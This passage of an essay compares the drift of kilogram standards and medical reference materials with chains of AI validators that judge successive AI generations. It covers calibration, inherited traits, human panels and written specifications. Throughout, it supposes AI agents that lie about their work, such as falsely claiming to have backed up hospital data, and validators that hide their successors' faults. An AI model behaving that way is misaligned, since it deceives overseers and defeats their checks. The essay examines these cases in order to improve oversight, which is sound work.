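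In early 2014, staff cleaned the prototype and compared the working standards with it. Stock (2015), in *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition*, reported that BIPM's unit had moved by 35 micrograms, five times the stated uncertainty. Every working standard had lost between 18 and 88 micrograms. Staff had noticed the standards drifting relative to each other, but they could not detect the shared drift without the prototype.

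Suppose three standards start with equal mass, then lose 30, 35 and 40 micrograms. Someone who compares them will find one 5 micrograms above the average and another 5 below it, but won't detect the average loss of 35, however many times they repeat the comparisons.

The real standards moved apart by much more than that, since one had lost 88 micrograms and another only 18. These differences could have been a warning that the whole set was drifting, but they didn't show in which direction. If the cause could only remove mass, unequal losses would suggest that every standard had lost some, but platinum-iridium also gains mass from contamination. Similarly, a developer whose validators increasingly disagree with each other would have reason to allow for more common drift, but couldn't tell its size or direction from the disagreement alone.

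The offset also did not grow steadily. Germany's national metrology institute, PTB, had to correct its own kilograms, and its *Information on the correction of measurement values of national prototypes* gives a correction of about 4 micrograms for calibrations in 2003, rising roughly linearly to 35 for those in 2013. If BIPM had taken out the prototype in 2003, it would have found a small offset after eleven years, and the staircase method might well have lengthened the next interval. But the offset grew by another 31 micrograms in the following ten years. If the rate of drift can change, a good result after one interval is weak evidence about the next.

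Agreement between countries did not help, because their institutes had all taken their values from BIPM. BIPM's *CCM.M-K4 Final Report* (2014), on the key comparison of 2011 and 2012, recommended calibrating national prototypes more often and learning more about how mass standards age.

### Wear, and a hierarchy that limits it

The standards that BIPM had used most had lost the most mass, so Stock suggested that weighing had worn them down. Six official copies of the prototype, which staff had also left in the safe, had changed relative to it by an average of only 1 microgram. An unused kilogram at the French Academy of Sciences had changed just as little. So neither time nor storage could explain the losses.

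de Mirandés (2016), in *Analysis of BIPM mass data focusing on the period 2010-2016*, fitted mathematical models to the weighing records. One standard, number 42′, had gone through about 1,760 weighings since 1992. It was still losing mass, by an estimated 7 to 14 micrograms between February 2014 and November 2016, depending on how many years of data went into the model. Standard number 9 had gone through about 300 weighings and was stable. The type of balance also mattered. One caused clear wear, while another seemed almost harmless despite handling far more weighings. Every comparison between working standards was a weighing too, so the checks that BIPM used to watch for drift may have added to it.

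*Report from the BIPM mass laboratories* (Stock, 2017) describes the hierarchy BIPM introduced in 2015, which keeps most of its standards out of daily use.

| Level | Number of standards | Planned use |
|---|---|---|
| International prototype and official copies | 7 | Two of the copies, once every ten years |
| Exceptional use | 3 | Once every five years, after cleaning |
| Limited use | 3 | Once a year |
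| Current use | 6 | Four to ten times a year |

BIPM also grouped its calibrations for other institutes into two batches a year. It uses two of the six current standards for each batch and assumes that the average mass of the other four stays the same. The yearly comparison with the standards at the level above tests that assumption. The first comparison, in 2016, led to a correction of 2.5 micrograms.

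BIPM soon found a different common drift under the new system, this time towards higher mass. In 2019, it compared the standards in current use with those for exceptional use. It then cleaned the exceptional-use standards, which lost 9 micrograms of contamination built up over five years, or about 1.8 a year. The standards in current use had presumably been getting dirty at a similar rate, but the yearly comparisons could not show this because the limited-use standards were probably getting dirty too. In February 2021, BIPM sent its customers estimated corrections that rose from 1.8 micrograms for 2015 to 7.2 for 2018. Stock notes that the estimates assume the same constant rate of contamination for both groups.

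Keeping standards in reserve protects against changes caused by use, but not against changes in storage. BIPM had to clean the standards to expose those.

### Standards that replace one another

A standard that runs out is a closer parallel to a validation chain for AI than a weight that wears, because each AI system is replaced by another. The World Health Organization provides such standards for biological medicines like heparin, a blood thinner made from animal tissue. Heparin is a mixture, and its mass alone does not determine its strength. Instead, the contents of a batch of sealed ampoules define its International Unit. Before the batch runs out, a group of laboratories compares a new batch with it, and their results determine the new batch's value.

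Because the current ampoules define the unit, their assigned value normally carries no calibration uncertainty. Any errors from earlier replacements remain, but a laboratory that uses the newest batch doesn't include them in its uncertainty budget. A developer would do the same if it accepted each AI generation as the new definition of good behaviour and reset the uncertainty to zero.

Heparin also shows how far apart two lines of standards can be. The United States used to have its own heparin unit, based on standards from the US Pharmacopeia. In October 2009, the Pharmacopeia matched its unit to the WHO's, and the US Food and Drug Administration warned doctors that a unit of heparin would be about 10% weaker. Replacement errors may not explain the whole gap, because the choice of test for heparin's activity also affects the result. But five replacements that each lost 2% would produce a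 gap of nearly 10%, and a laboratory using only one line of standards would not have noticed it.

One protection against drift is to keep some ampoules from every batch and compare each new batch with all the earlier ones, as long as those have not deteriorated. AI developers could do this more easily because a stored copy of a model does not deteriorate or run out.

If each new validator agrees with its predecessor on 98% of a fixed set of 1,000 transcripts, every replacement looks harmless, but after five replacements the newest validator could disagree with the first on as many as 100 transcripts. People could read the transcripts they disagree on to decide whether the validators had improved or drifted. They would also have to read a random sample of the rest, because all six validators might be making the same mistake.

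### What changes when the weights do not

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. If a developer freezes them, they stay the same no matter how many transcripts the model judges. By the VIM's definition, a frozen validator with fixed instructions and tools does not drift.

A validator's instructions and tools often change. An engineer may shorten the prompt to save money, or a supplier may replace a model without changing its name. Each change is an adjustment, so the old error rates no longer apply. The systems under test also change. In an earlier example, an unchanged validator's sensitivity fell from 60% to 20% because the next generation of agents lied more skilfully.

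A control chart would catch some of this drift if it had enough cases. Suppose a developer builds 100 faulty transcripts every month and expects the validator to flag 60 of them. The usual control limits would be about 45 and 75. If the validator's sensitivity dropped to 50%, the count would be 45 or lower in only about 18% of months, so the developer would wait more than five months on average for a signal. With 1,000 transcripts a month, the first count after the drop would almost certainly fall below the lower limit.

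The choice of transcripts matters more than their number. If the developer always builds them with the same old model, the chart will record changes in the validator's prompt and tools but miss the effect of more skilful agents, because the transcripts won't contain the newer agents' lies. Some transcripts therefore have to come from the newest generation of agents, with faults that people planted in those agents or found by slower methods.

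Reference cases are the part of an AI validation that wears out with use. Each time developers tune a validator on them, or let them leak into training data, good results on those cases become weaker evidence. A hierarchy like BIPM's would suit them. A developer could use one large set every week and a second only once per generation, while an outside body kept a third sealed and opened it every few generations. But sealed cases also age, much as the idle kilograms collected dirt. After three generations they would still be secret, but the faults they contain might no longer resemble those of the newest systems.

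### Traits that pass from model to model

Developers often train new models partly on text that older models wrote. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that traits can pass between models this way even when the text seems unrelated to those traits.

Researchers instructed a language model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a plain sequence, they trained a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In a more worrying version, the first model had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure computer code. Even after the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666, a copy trained on its numbers gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1%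 for copies trained on numbers from normal models.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain this. If two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the first model's output moves the second model towards the first, whatever the output is about.

A follow-up, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025), found that the effect is fragile. It depends heavily on a few places in the text where models with different traits would have chosen different words or numbers. Rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

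For a validation chain, the risk seems greatest between versions that share starting weights, for example when a developer makes several models from one base. A new generation trained from scratch would have different starting weights, so this route would probably be much weaker. The new generation could still pick up its predecessor's habits from text that openly displays them. The experiments used brief training on one teacher's output, so it is hard to predict how strong the effect would be in an ordinary training run.

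Inherited traits would be a form of common drift. If an older model passes a fault to its successor and then helps to validate that successor, it may not detect the fault. Reading the training data might not reveal it either, since people would see only lists of numbers. To find the fault, a developer would need a validator from a different line of models, or a behavioural test that didn't rely on either model's judgement.

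### Whether AI checking speeds up drift

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect drift for economic reasons. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power grows, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time, so the gap widens between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check. Alignment then needs constant maintenance, and a fixed amount of human oversight can sustain it only up to a point. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence" as shared blind spots spread.

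The history of the kilogram supports the warning about confidence, because BIPM's working standards kept agreeing with each other while the whole set drifted. But a shared blind spot only hides drift and does not speed it up. AI checks would speed up drift only if they changed the systems themselves, as weighing changed the working standards.

A validator can start to miss more lies without itself changing if a developer uses its verdicts to choose training data. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 88 are honest, 10 contain an obvious lie and 2 contain a subtle one. The validator removes nine of the obvious lies and neither of the subtle ones. If the next model learns to reproduce the remaining answers, it will lie in about 3% of its answers instead of 12%, but two-thirds of its lies will be subtle. The validator caught 75% of the lies in the original answers but will catch only 30% of the new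 model's. Dividing the new flagged rate by the old 75% would therefore give less than half the true rate of lying.

If the developer keeps a validator's verdicts out of training, AI checking need not speed up drift. It could even slow drift by leaving people more time for the checks that only they can do. So the stronger claim holds only under certain conditions, some of which developers can control. However, if developers keep trying new candidates until one passes, even a validator that takes no part in training influences which candidate is chosen.

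### When to recalibrate

Events such as the arrival of a new system would be better triggers for recalibrating AI validators than fixed dates, because an unchanged validator can stay accurate for a year on one system and fail on the day that system's successor arrives. ILAC and OIML's method of counting hours of use also transfers poorly, since running a model doesn't wear it out.

| Event | Sensible response |
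|---|---|
| The validator's model version, instructions or tools change | Calibrate again before relying on its verdicts |
| A new generation arrives, or an existing system starts a new kind of task | Calibrate on new cases, including the hardest that people can still check |
| A control chart crosses its limits | Suspend verdicts until someone finds the cause |
| Reference cases leak, or someone trains on them | Replace the cases and repeat the calibration |
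| A model related to the validator helped to write the new system's training data | Add a validator from an unrelated line |
| The validator misses more incidents in real use than its error rates predict | Recalibrate, and review its earlier verdicts |

The last of these needs some arithmetic, because even a well-calibrated validator misses some lies. A validator with a sensitivity of 60% should miss about four out of ten lies that are discovered later. If its sensitivity is still 60%, it would miss eight or more out of ten only about once in 80 times. But the lies that are discovered may be unusually easy or hard to detect, so a surprising count is a reason to recalibrate but doesn't provide a new estimate of the sensitivity.

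A developer would also need a deadline for recalibration in case no trigger occurs, because triggers mostly reveal problems that someone is already looking for. BIPM's staff were watching their standards closely, but they could not have found the offset by comparing those standards with one another.

### Correcting the record and repairing the successors

Once BIPM knew the size of its error, correcting the records was fairly simple. It used a mathematical model of the change over the years to update certificates for one-kilogram standards calibrated from 2003 to 2013. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM, 2015) recommended that national institutes use the new values and consider whether they had to inform their own customers. The committee decided to leave the published results of key comparisons unchanged. PTB, which had passed the error on, offered corrected certificates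 to some customers whose last calibration was no more than five years old.

CIPM noted that institutes claim uncertainties of 28 to 1,850 micrograms for calibrating a kilogram, so an error of 35 micrograms would matter only to the few most accurate institutes. Customers could keep using the same weights and just correct their recorded masses.

A developer could correct an AI validator's past results in the same way if it had kept the original counts. Suppose a recalibration shows that a validator's sensitivity was 30% all along, not 60% as previously estimated. With 3% of messages flagged and a specificity of 99%, the estimated deception rate rises from 3.4% to 6.9%. If the developer's limit was 5%, the corrected estimate would reverse the system's pass.

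By then, the accepted system may already have helped to validate its successor and written some of the successor's training data. If the system was a less accurate validator than people thought, they can measure its error rates again and recalculate the verdict on the successor. If it was deceptive, it may have lied about some faults and not others. An average error rate cannot correct for this, so people would have to repeat the successor's validation without the deceptive system.

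The successor may also have inherited the fault, and correcting its certificate would not remove it. The developer could train the successor further to remove the fault, but if the same validator guided the training and judged the result, the successor might learn only to hide the fault better. The developer should therefore keep at least one validator out of the repair. A safer but more expensive option is to retrain from the last version that people still have reason to trust, without the suspect data.

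The developer can go back only if it has kept the old weights and knows which model wrote which data and approved which successor. This record adds nothing to an uncertainty budget, but the developer could use it to identify which systems to withdraw.

The number of those systems depends on the interval between outside checks. One reason ILAC and OIML give for not letting intervals grow too long is the risk of having to withdraw many certificates. In a validation chain with an outside check every fifth generation, a check could reveal a fault that entered just after the previous check. The developer would then have to re-examine five accepted systems and might have to discard them all.

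## The primary reference

An outside check needs a reference that doesn't depend on the systems in the chain. The proposal's sixth premise is that such a reference exists and that people can apply it to the newest system. Metrologists have used three kinds of reference for mass: an object, a constant of nature and an agreed value.

### The object and the constant

From 1889 until 20 May 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of the international prototype, so the prototype's mass had no uncertainty and could not be wrong. As NIST's *Kilogram* explains, its mass was always exactly 1 kg, even if it gained or lost material. If a technician had filed a milligram off it, the mass of everything else, expressed in kilograms, would have increased by one part in a million.

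Over about a century, most of the prototype's official copies gained mass relative to it, by around 50 micrograms on average. The copies may have become heavier or the prototype lighter, and comparing them again couldn't show which had happened. NIST thinks a combination is most likely.

The present definition of the kilogram fixes the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A constant doesn't wear out or collect dirt, but laboratories can't compare a mass with it directly, so they need an experiment that connects it to the mass of a particular piece of metal. Metrologists call this a realisation of the definition, and every realisation has an uncertainty even though the definition is exact.

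BIPM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) describes two methods. One uses a Kibble balance, which supports a weight with an electromagnetic force. The operators first find the current *I* in a coil that balances the weight, so that *mg* = *kI*. Here *g* is the local gravitational acceleration and *k* depends on the coil and its magnet. Since *k* is hard to measure directly, they then move the coil through the same magnetic field at speed *v* and measure the voltage it generates, *V* = *kv*. Combining the two equations eliminates *k*:

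*m* = *VI* / (*gv*)

Quantum electrical standards link the voltage and the current to the Planck constant.

The other method counts atoms. Specialists make a nearly perfect silicon sphere, about 94 millimetres across, and measure its volume and the spacing of its atoms. This gives the number of atoms, about 2 × 10²⁵, and the Planck constant gives the mass of each one.

Both methods are much harder than comparing two weights. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição et al., 2026) reports that BIPM compared most of the participants' weights with an uncertainty of 1.5 micrograms, while the best realisation had an uncertainty of about 12 micrograms.

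### Why laboratories still need an agreed value

In principle, any institute with a working realisation of the kilogram can now calibrate weights independently, but the realisations have not agreed well enough. Stock and Davidson (2026) note in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* that in 2017 some measurements of the Planck constant differed by as much as four standard uncertainties. In a 2021 comparison, Canada's Kibble balance and Germany's silicon spheres gave results for a kilogram that differed by 50 micrograms, with a combined uncertainty of 18 micrograms. The two institutes would have certified different masses for the same weight, although both values were traceable to the Planck constant.

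The international committee for mass therefore asked institutes to use a common value from 2021. This value is an average of the three most recent comparisons, expressed relative to the old prototype's scale, which BIPM maintains with its working standards. The table shows the calculation for 2026.

| Step | Micrograms relative to the old scale |
|---|---|
| 2019 comparison | −18.8 |
| 2021 comparison | −15.2 |
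| 2024 comparison | −10.7 |
| Mean of the three | −14.9 |
| Previous agreed value, from 2023 | −7 |
| Change needed to reach the mean | −7.9 |
| Largest change after applying the limit | −5 |
| New agreed value | −12 |

Since 1 March 2026, laboratories have traced mass to this value. The old prototype now has a mass of 1 kg minus 12 micrograms, with a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms.

Stock and Davidson calculate an uncertainty of only 4.7 micrograms for the mean. The committee chose 20 micrograms because it is typical of a mature realisation, and BIPM notes that it is large enough to bring the most accurate experiments into agreement. The limit on changes protects users from sudden shifts when the experiments improve or different institutes take part. It leaves the agreed value 2.9 micrograms from the mean, which is small compared with the 20-microgram uncertainty.

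The committee intends to stop using an agreed value once the realisations are consistent enough. One condition is that at least five experiments give consistent results in two consecutive comparisons. In the 2024 comparison, the gap between the Canadian and German results fell to 28 micrograms, and Stock and colleagues' chi-squared test gave 5.5, well below the consistency limit of 16.9.

Even then, the realisations may share errors. Taiwan's institute, for example, measured only the surface layer of its silicon sphere and relied on Germany's institute for the sphere's volume and atomic spacing. If the German figures were wrong, both results could be wrong in the same direction.

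### Medical tests without a physical unit

No constant of nature defines good conduct, but doctors also rely on measurements that have no natural unit. The international standard ISO 17511 sets requirements for traceability in laboratory medicine. *Harmonising ctDNA Measurement in Haematological Malignancies* explains that the calibration chain should extend to the highest reference available, which may not be an SI unit.

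Like heparin, some hormones are mixtures. According to *Establishment of a WHO Reference Reagent for anti-Mullerian hormone*, laboratories have used World Health Organization standards to bring tests for these hormones into agreement.

The unit for anti-Müllerian hormone, which doctors measure to help plan fertility treatment, is an imperfect but useful convention. Laboratories report the hormone in nanograms, but the origin of that nanogram is unclear. Developers transferred it from one test to the next by comparing results on blood serum, so it may not correspond to a true nanogram. There is still good reason to keep it, because doctors use the results of one such test to calculate the dose of a fertility drug. If a laboratory adopted a more accurate unit that raised every result by 20%, patients could get the wrong dose until someone changed the formula.

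Laboratories can also trace part of a measurement when they have no reference for the whole. *Harmonising ctDNA Measurement in Haematological Malignancies* notes that many measurands for tumour DNA in blood lack universally accepted reference methods and materials, and suggests basing them on counts of individual DNA molecules, which can be traceable to the SI. People evaluating AI could similarly separate facts from judgements. An agent's log may show that a test failed, but someone still has to judge whether the agent's message about the failure was misleading.

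*Estimation of the measurement uncertainty* recommends that clinical laboratories describe their traceability chains in a table or flow chart, up to the point where traceability begins. An AI validation report could do the same, so that readers can see whether its chain starts with people, a document or another model. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* warns that expert consensus labels and carefully prepared datasets are not automatically higher-order standards, so a good dataset is not enough to make a primary reference.

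### Candidates for an AI reference

A primary reference for AI should be stable, so that it gives the same verdict on the same case years later. It should also be authoritative, so that people accept it as settling the question. And people must be able to apply it to the newest system. The table compares five candidates.

| Candidate | Stable? | Authoritative? | Applicable to the newest system? |
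|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of human judges | People's judgement may shift | For conduct they understand | Yes, but slowly, and only if they can follow the evidence |
| Written specification | Each version is, but developers revise it | Depends on who wrote and accepted it | Only through a person or model that interprets it |
| Tasks with known answers | Until the answers leak | For facts, less so for conduct | Yes, for suitable tasks |
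| Formal proof | Yes | Only for the statement proved | For some software rules, rarely for conduct |
| Real-world outcomes | The events are, but records may be incomplete | Close to what people care about | Only after release |

### Panels of human judges

In principle, people can judge a model's conduct without relying on an earlier AI system. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) tested how closely public opinion matches the Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model about 80% of the time.

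Agreement was high on honesty, which is encouraging for a measurand such as deception. Most of the larger disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. But the 80% figure measures agreement between people and a model, not among people. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings, so the agreement doesn't test the written document alone.

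A larger panel can reduce individual mistakes, though not shared ones. If five people each judge 80% of cases correctly and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right about 94% of the time.

Panels may also drift, partly because of AI. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl had 767 Americans read an argument by ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one person to save five. The participants' judgements tended to follow the argument, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Most believed they would have made the same judgement without it. In another 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social media with an AI assistant that favoured one side. Their writing and the opinions they gave afterwards shifted towards the side the assistant favoured.

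These experiments show how a human panel could lose its independence from the chain. If most people use the fourth generation of a system every day, its tendencies may influence how they judge the fifth. But the experiments measured opinions soon after a brief exposure, so they don't show that years of AI use will change a whole society's standards.

To look for such a shift, a developer could keep transcripts that people labelled years earlier and ask a new panel to label them again. Different labels would reveal a change, provided the instructions and the mix of people were comparable. The developer would still have to decide whether people's judgement had drifted or improved.

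Panels also can't judge work that their members don't understand, such as a large software system, however many people take part.

### A written specification

A specification, or constitution, comes closest to a definition of good conduct for AI. Like the Planck constant, it needs a realisation, because someone has to decide how it applies to a particular answer.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three AI judges the full Model Spec and 5,000 answers from OpenAI models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%, and o3 flagged 35.5%. The uncertainty from counting is only about 0.7 percentage points for each rate, so most of the gap between Claude and the others came from how the judges applied the spec.

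Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Two judges who flagged answers at random, one at Claude's rate and the other at o3's, would agree about 51% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.42 across all three judges.

In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that avoided evolution and climate change. The model wrote a detailed outline that left out both. o3 accepted the answer because it contained no false science, while Claude objected that omitting well-established theories made it less accurate. The Model Spec did not make clear whether this omission was a violation. Zhang and colleagues designed their scenarios to make values conflict, so judges would probably agree more often on ordinary conversations.

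Sometimes no answer clearly complies with the document. For example, a request might have a legitimate research purpose but also carry some risk, so refusing could violate the instruction to assume good intentions, and helping could violate a safety rule. Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, and in 5.1% of those where the models disagreed strongly. Some of these failures exposed contradictions or ambiguities in the document.

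*SpecEval* (2025) tested AI judges with specifications from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Changing the specification shifted the judges' relative scores mostly by less than 0.05, but two judges could differ by more than 0.09 on the same model and specification. Anyone who uses a written reference therefore needs to name both the document and who or what applied it.

Specifications also change often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. The first changed which kinds of instructions take priority over others and added principles for agents. Later updates expanded the guidance on mental health and added rules for teenage users.

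Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023 and a new one in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude had struggled to apply the original instructions to new situations. According to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026), the new version relies more on principles than on rigid rules but keeps some absolute bans. Principles can cover situations that nobody foresaw, but they leave more to interpretation. The new constitution could therefore be better guidance for Claude but a less precise reference for measuring its conduct.

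Authority over the reference is a separate difficulty, because AI developers write the specifications for their own models, whereas scale manufacturers don't each write their own definition of the kilogram. Publishing the specification and consulting the public can help, but the developer still decides which changes to accept.

### Tasks with known answers

Judges agree much more closely when they have the correct answer. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), three judges checked models' replies to physics questions, some of which had no valid answer, against known answers. Kappa ranged from 0.84 to 0.99 and was lowest for one set of badly formed questions, where the judges sometimes found it hard to tell an answer from an evasion.

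Knowing the right answer makes it easier to measure accuracy, but an accurate system can still be dishonest. Engineers could measure honesty more directly by giving an agent a task they know is impossible, such as recovering a file when every copy is gone. If the agent claims to have recovered it, the claim is false, however capable the agent is.

Such tasks are especially useful in a validation chain because people only need to know one fact that the newest system can't change, and don't need to match its abilities. But the tasks cover only a few kinds of deception, and like other reference cases, they lose their value if agents recognise them or developers train on them.

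### Formal proof

A formal proof shows that a precisely stated conclusion follows from its assumptions. A computer can check every step, and a valid proof doesn't drift over time. Engineers might prove that a program never sends a payment unless an approval field contains "yes". This would remain true whichever AI system requested the payment, as long as the program and its surroundings matched the proof's assumptions.

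But the proof would not show that the person who approved the payment understood it. Most rules about conduct involve facts like this, which a computer can't read from a data field. No accepted formal definition of deception covers everything people mean by the word, and a proof about a simplified definition would be conclusive only for that definition.

Even deciding which rules a computer can check may be hard. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had AI models sort written rules by whether software could verify them mechanically. On 231 conditions from regulatory texts, agreement measured by kappa was only 0.20 to 0.50. The models disagreed about 65% of the conditions from the EU's AI Act and 33% of those from rules for AI agents. In one test with reworded conditions, Claude Opus reversed its label on 33% of borderline cases, compared with 5% of control cases.

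This evidence concerns the models' judgement, not the limits of proof. Still, the models tended to be overconfident about agent rules that mentioned data fields, such as a field recording a customer's consent. If people let AI systems decide what to prove, they might get a valid proof of the wrong thing.

### Real-world outcomes

Outcomes are closer to what people ultimately care about than any test score, and they can also reveal problems quickly. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after its release because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content.

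Even in that example, OpenAI learned about the problem through a monitoring system, which is itself a validator because it selects what to flag. Other outcomes take longer to appear. If false claims about hospital backups usually come to light after a year, and a new AI generation arrives every four months, people may have built three more generations by the time they learn about a fault in one.

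A good outcome doesn't prove good conduct. An agent may falsely claim to have backed up a hospital's data, but if the hospital never loses that data, nobody will be harmed or have a reason to investigate. Developers can use outcomes to correct earlier verdicts, but they can't wait for them before deciding whether to release a system.

### An agreed value for conduct

None of these candidates passes all three tests, so a developer would have to combine them. The most promising arrangement resembles the one used for the kilogram. Several independent human panels would apply one fixed version of a written specification to the same cases from the newest system. Before the panels judged anything, the developer would settle as much as possible using known facts, such as which tasks had failed.

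Suppose three panels estimate the rate of deception after failed tasks at 4.1%, 5.0% and 6.2%. The mean is 5.1%, with a standard uncertainty of about 0.6 percentage points, but a single panel's estimate typically differs from the mean by about 1 point. If people will later use one panel at a time, they could follow the mass committee's example and assign the larger uncertainty of about 1 point.

To take part in the kilogram comparison, institutes needed a standard uncertainty below 200 micrograms, a peer-reviewed publication with a detailed uncertainty budget, and evidence that their results were reproducible. Panels could face similar requirements. They should also avoid sharing an AI assistant, because it could mislead them all.

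The sixth premise could therefore hold for narrow conduct that people can still judge from a full record. Such checks would be too slow for daily use but possible once per generation. The premise does not yet hold for work that people can't understand even with plenty of time. Impossible tasks and later outcomes would reveal only some of the faults in such work.

### A standard of conduct can be wrong

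The main objection is that the comparison with a unit is misleading. People chose the size of the kilogram by convention. If they had made it 1% heavier, their measurements would have had different numbers but been just as correct. A standard of conduct, though, can be wrong even if every judge applies it in the same way, as a specification would be if it allowed an AI system to trick elderly customers into buying things they didn't need.

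Zhang and colleagues describe a case that raises this problem. A user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and all five OpenAI models refused. They considered the refusals a violation of the Model Spec, which tells models to present views from across the range of opinion. Others might think that the models were right to refuse and that the Spec should change. If so, a validator perfectly calibrated to the Spec would count good conduct as a fault.

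OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that models often face questions with no single morally correct answer that everyone can accept. People may need a convention for such questions, just as drivers need to agree on a side of the road. But disagreement on some questions doesn't make every answer equally good, and adopting a convention doesn't settle whether it is fair.

A critic can also think a specification is well written without accepting its basic approach. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* judges the document on the assumption that OpenAI has already decided to use a chain of command, in which some instructions take priority over others. That leaves open whether the decision was right, and consistent scores could not settle that question.

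The best reply is that a conventional reference can still keep results consistent across generations. If people judge the first and fifth systems by the same standard, they can find that the fifth hides failures three times as often, even without a complete theory of honesty. If the standard weren't fixed, they couldn't tell whether the system had become worse or the judges stricter.

Consistency is useful even when the standard is flawed. If laboratories share a reference and keep good records, they can correct its error in all their results, as they did with the 35-microgram offset. The nanogram unit used for anti-Müllerian hormone is useful for the same reason, although it may not equal a true nanogram.

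But consistency doesn't show that the standard is good, that it covers the most important faults, or that a low score is safe. A flawed standard may also do more damage as systems become more capable. Advice that slightly favours one side in a business dispute may do little harm when a chatbot gives it to one person, but much more when agents act on it in thousands of negotiations.

People should therefore report a "rate of violations of version 3 of the specification" instead of a "misalignment rate", so that others can still argue that version 3 is wrong.

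### Changing the reference without breaking the chain

If a standard of conduct can be wrong, people must be able to improve it. The kilogram shows how to do this without losing the connection to earlier results. BIPM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) recommends that calibration certificates name the agreed value they rely on and its starting date. Laboratories also know exactly how much the scale changed.

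Suppose a weight was certified at 30 micrograms above 1 kg in 2024 and at 28 micrograms above in late 2026. The change of scale lowered every one-kilogram result by 5 micrograms, so an unchanged weight would have been certified at 25 micrograms above in late 2026. The weight has therefore gained about 3 micrograms, although its certified value has fallen.

A new specification is harder to correct for because it may affect each AI system differently. The table gives invented deception rates for two systems under two versions of a specification.

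| | Fourth generation | Fifth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Version 2, with a broader definition | 8.0% | 6.0% |

The rate fell under both versions, but it would seem to rise from 5% to 6% if the developer measured each system only by the version current at the time. One conversion factor would not have revealed the fall, because the broader definition added 3 percentage points for the fourth generation and 2.5 for the fifth. The developer has to test both systems under both versions, which means keeping the older system and the older text.

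In OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested models on 596 prompts covering the Model Spec. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 89% for the newer GPT-5 Thinking. They think the results reflect real improvement, but they expected some increase anyway because the Model Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. Also testing every model against an old version of the spec would help separate the two effects. Outsiders could try this too, since OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it planned to publish new versions regularly in a public repository.

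The judge needs a version number as well. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers and received the highest score. That may be because it followed the Model Spec best, but *SpecEval* found that two other AI judges slightly favoured their own answers. If a developer replaces the judge and the specification together, they can't tell which one changed the scores. They should replace one at a time, or test every combination.

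New transcripts chosen to illustrate a revised specification must also be commutable with real conduct, just as *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch* requires new medical reference materials to be commutable with patients' samples.

The kilogram procedure's limit on the size of each change would be a poor model for AI. The mass committee can limit each change to 5 micrograms because stability matters more to users than a tiny improvement in accuracy. But if people discover that a specification permits serious harm, they should correct it completely and at once. They can preserve the calibration chain by reporting results under both the old and new versions.

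People also need to know whether AI systems helped to revise the reference. In its work on public opinion, OpenAI tried an automated process in which a reasoning model proposed changes to the Model Spec and an AI judge tested them. Researchers also developed proposals themselves, and the company reviewed proposals before adopting any. If AI systems took over more of this work, each generation could influence the standard used to judge its successors, and the reference would no longer be independent of the chain.
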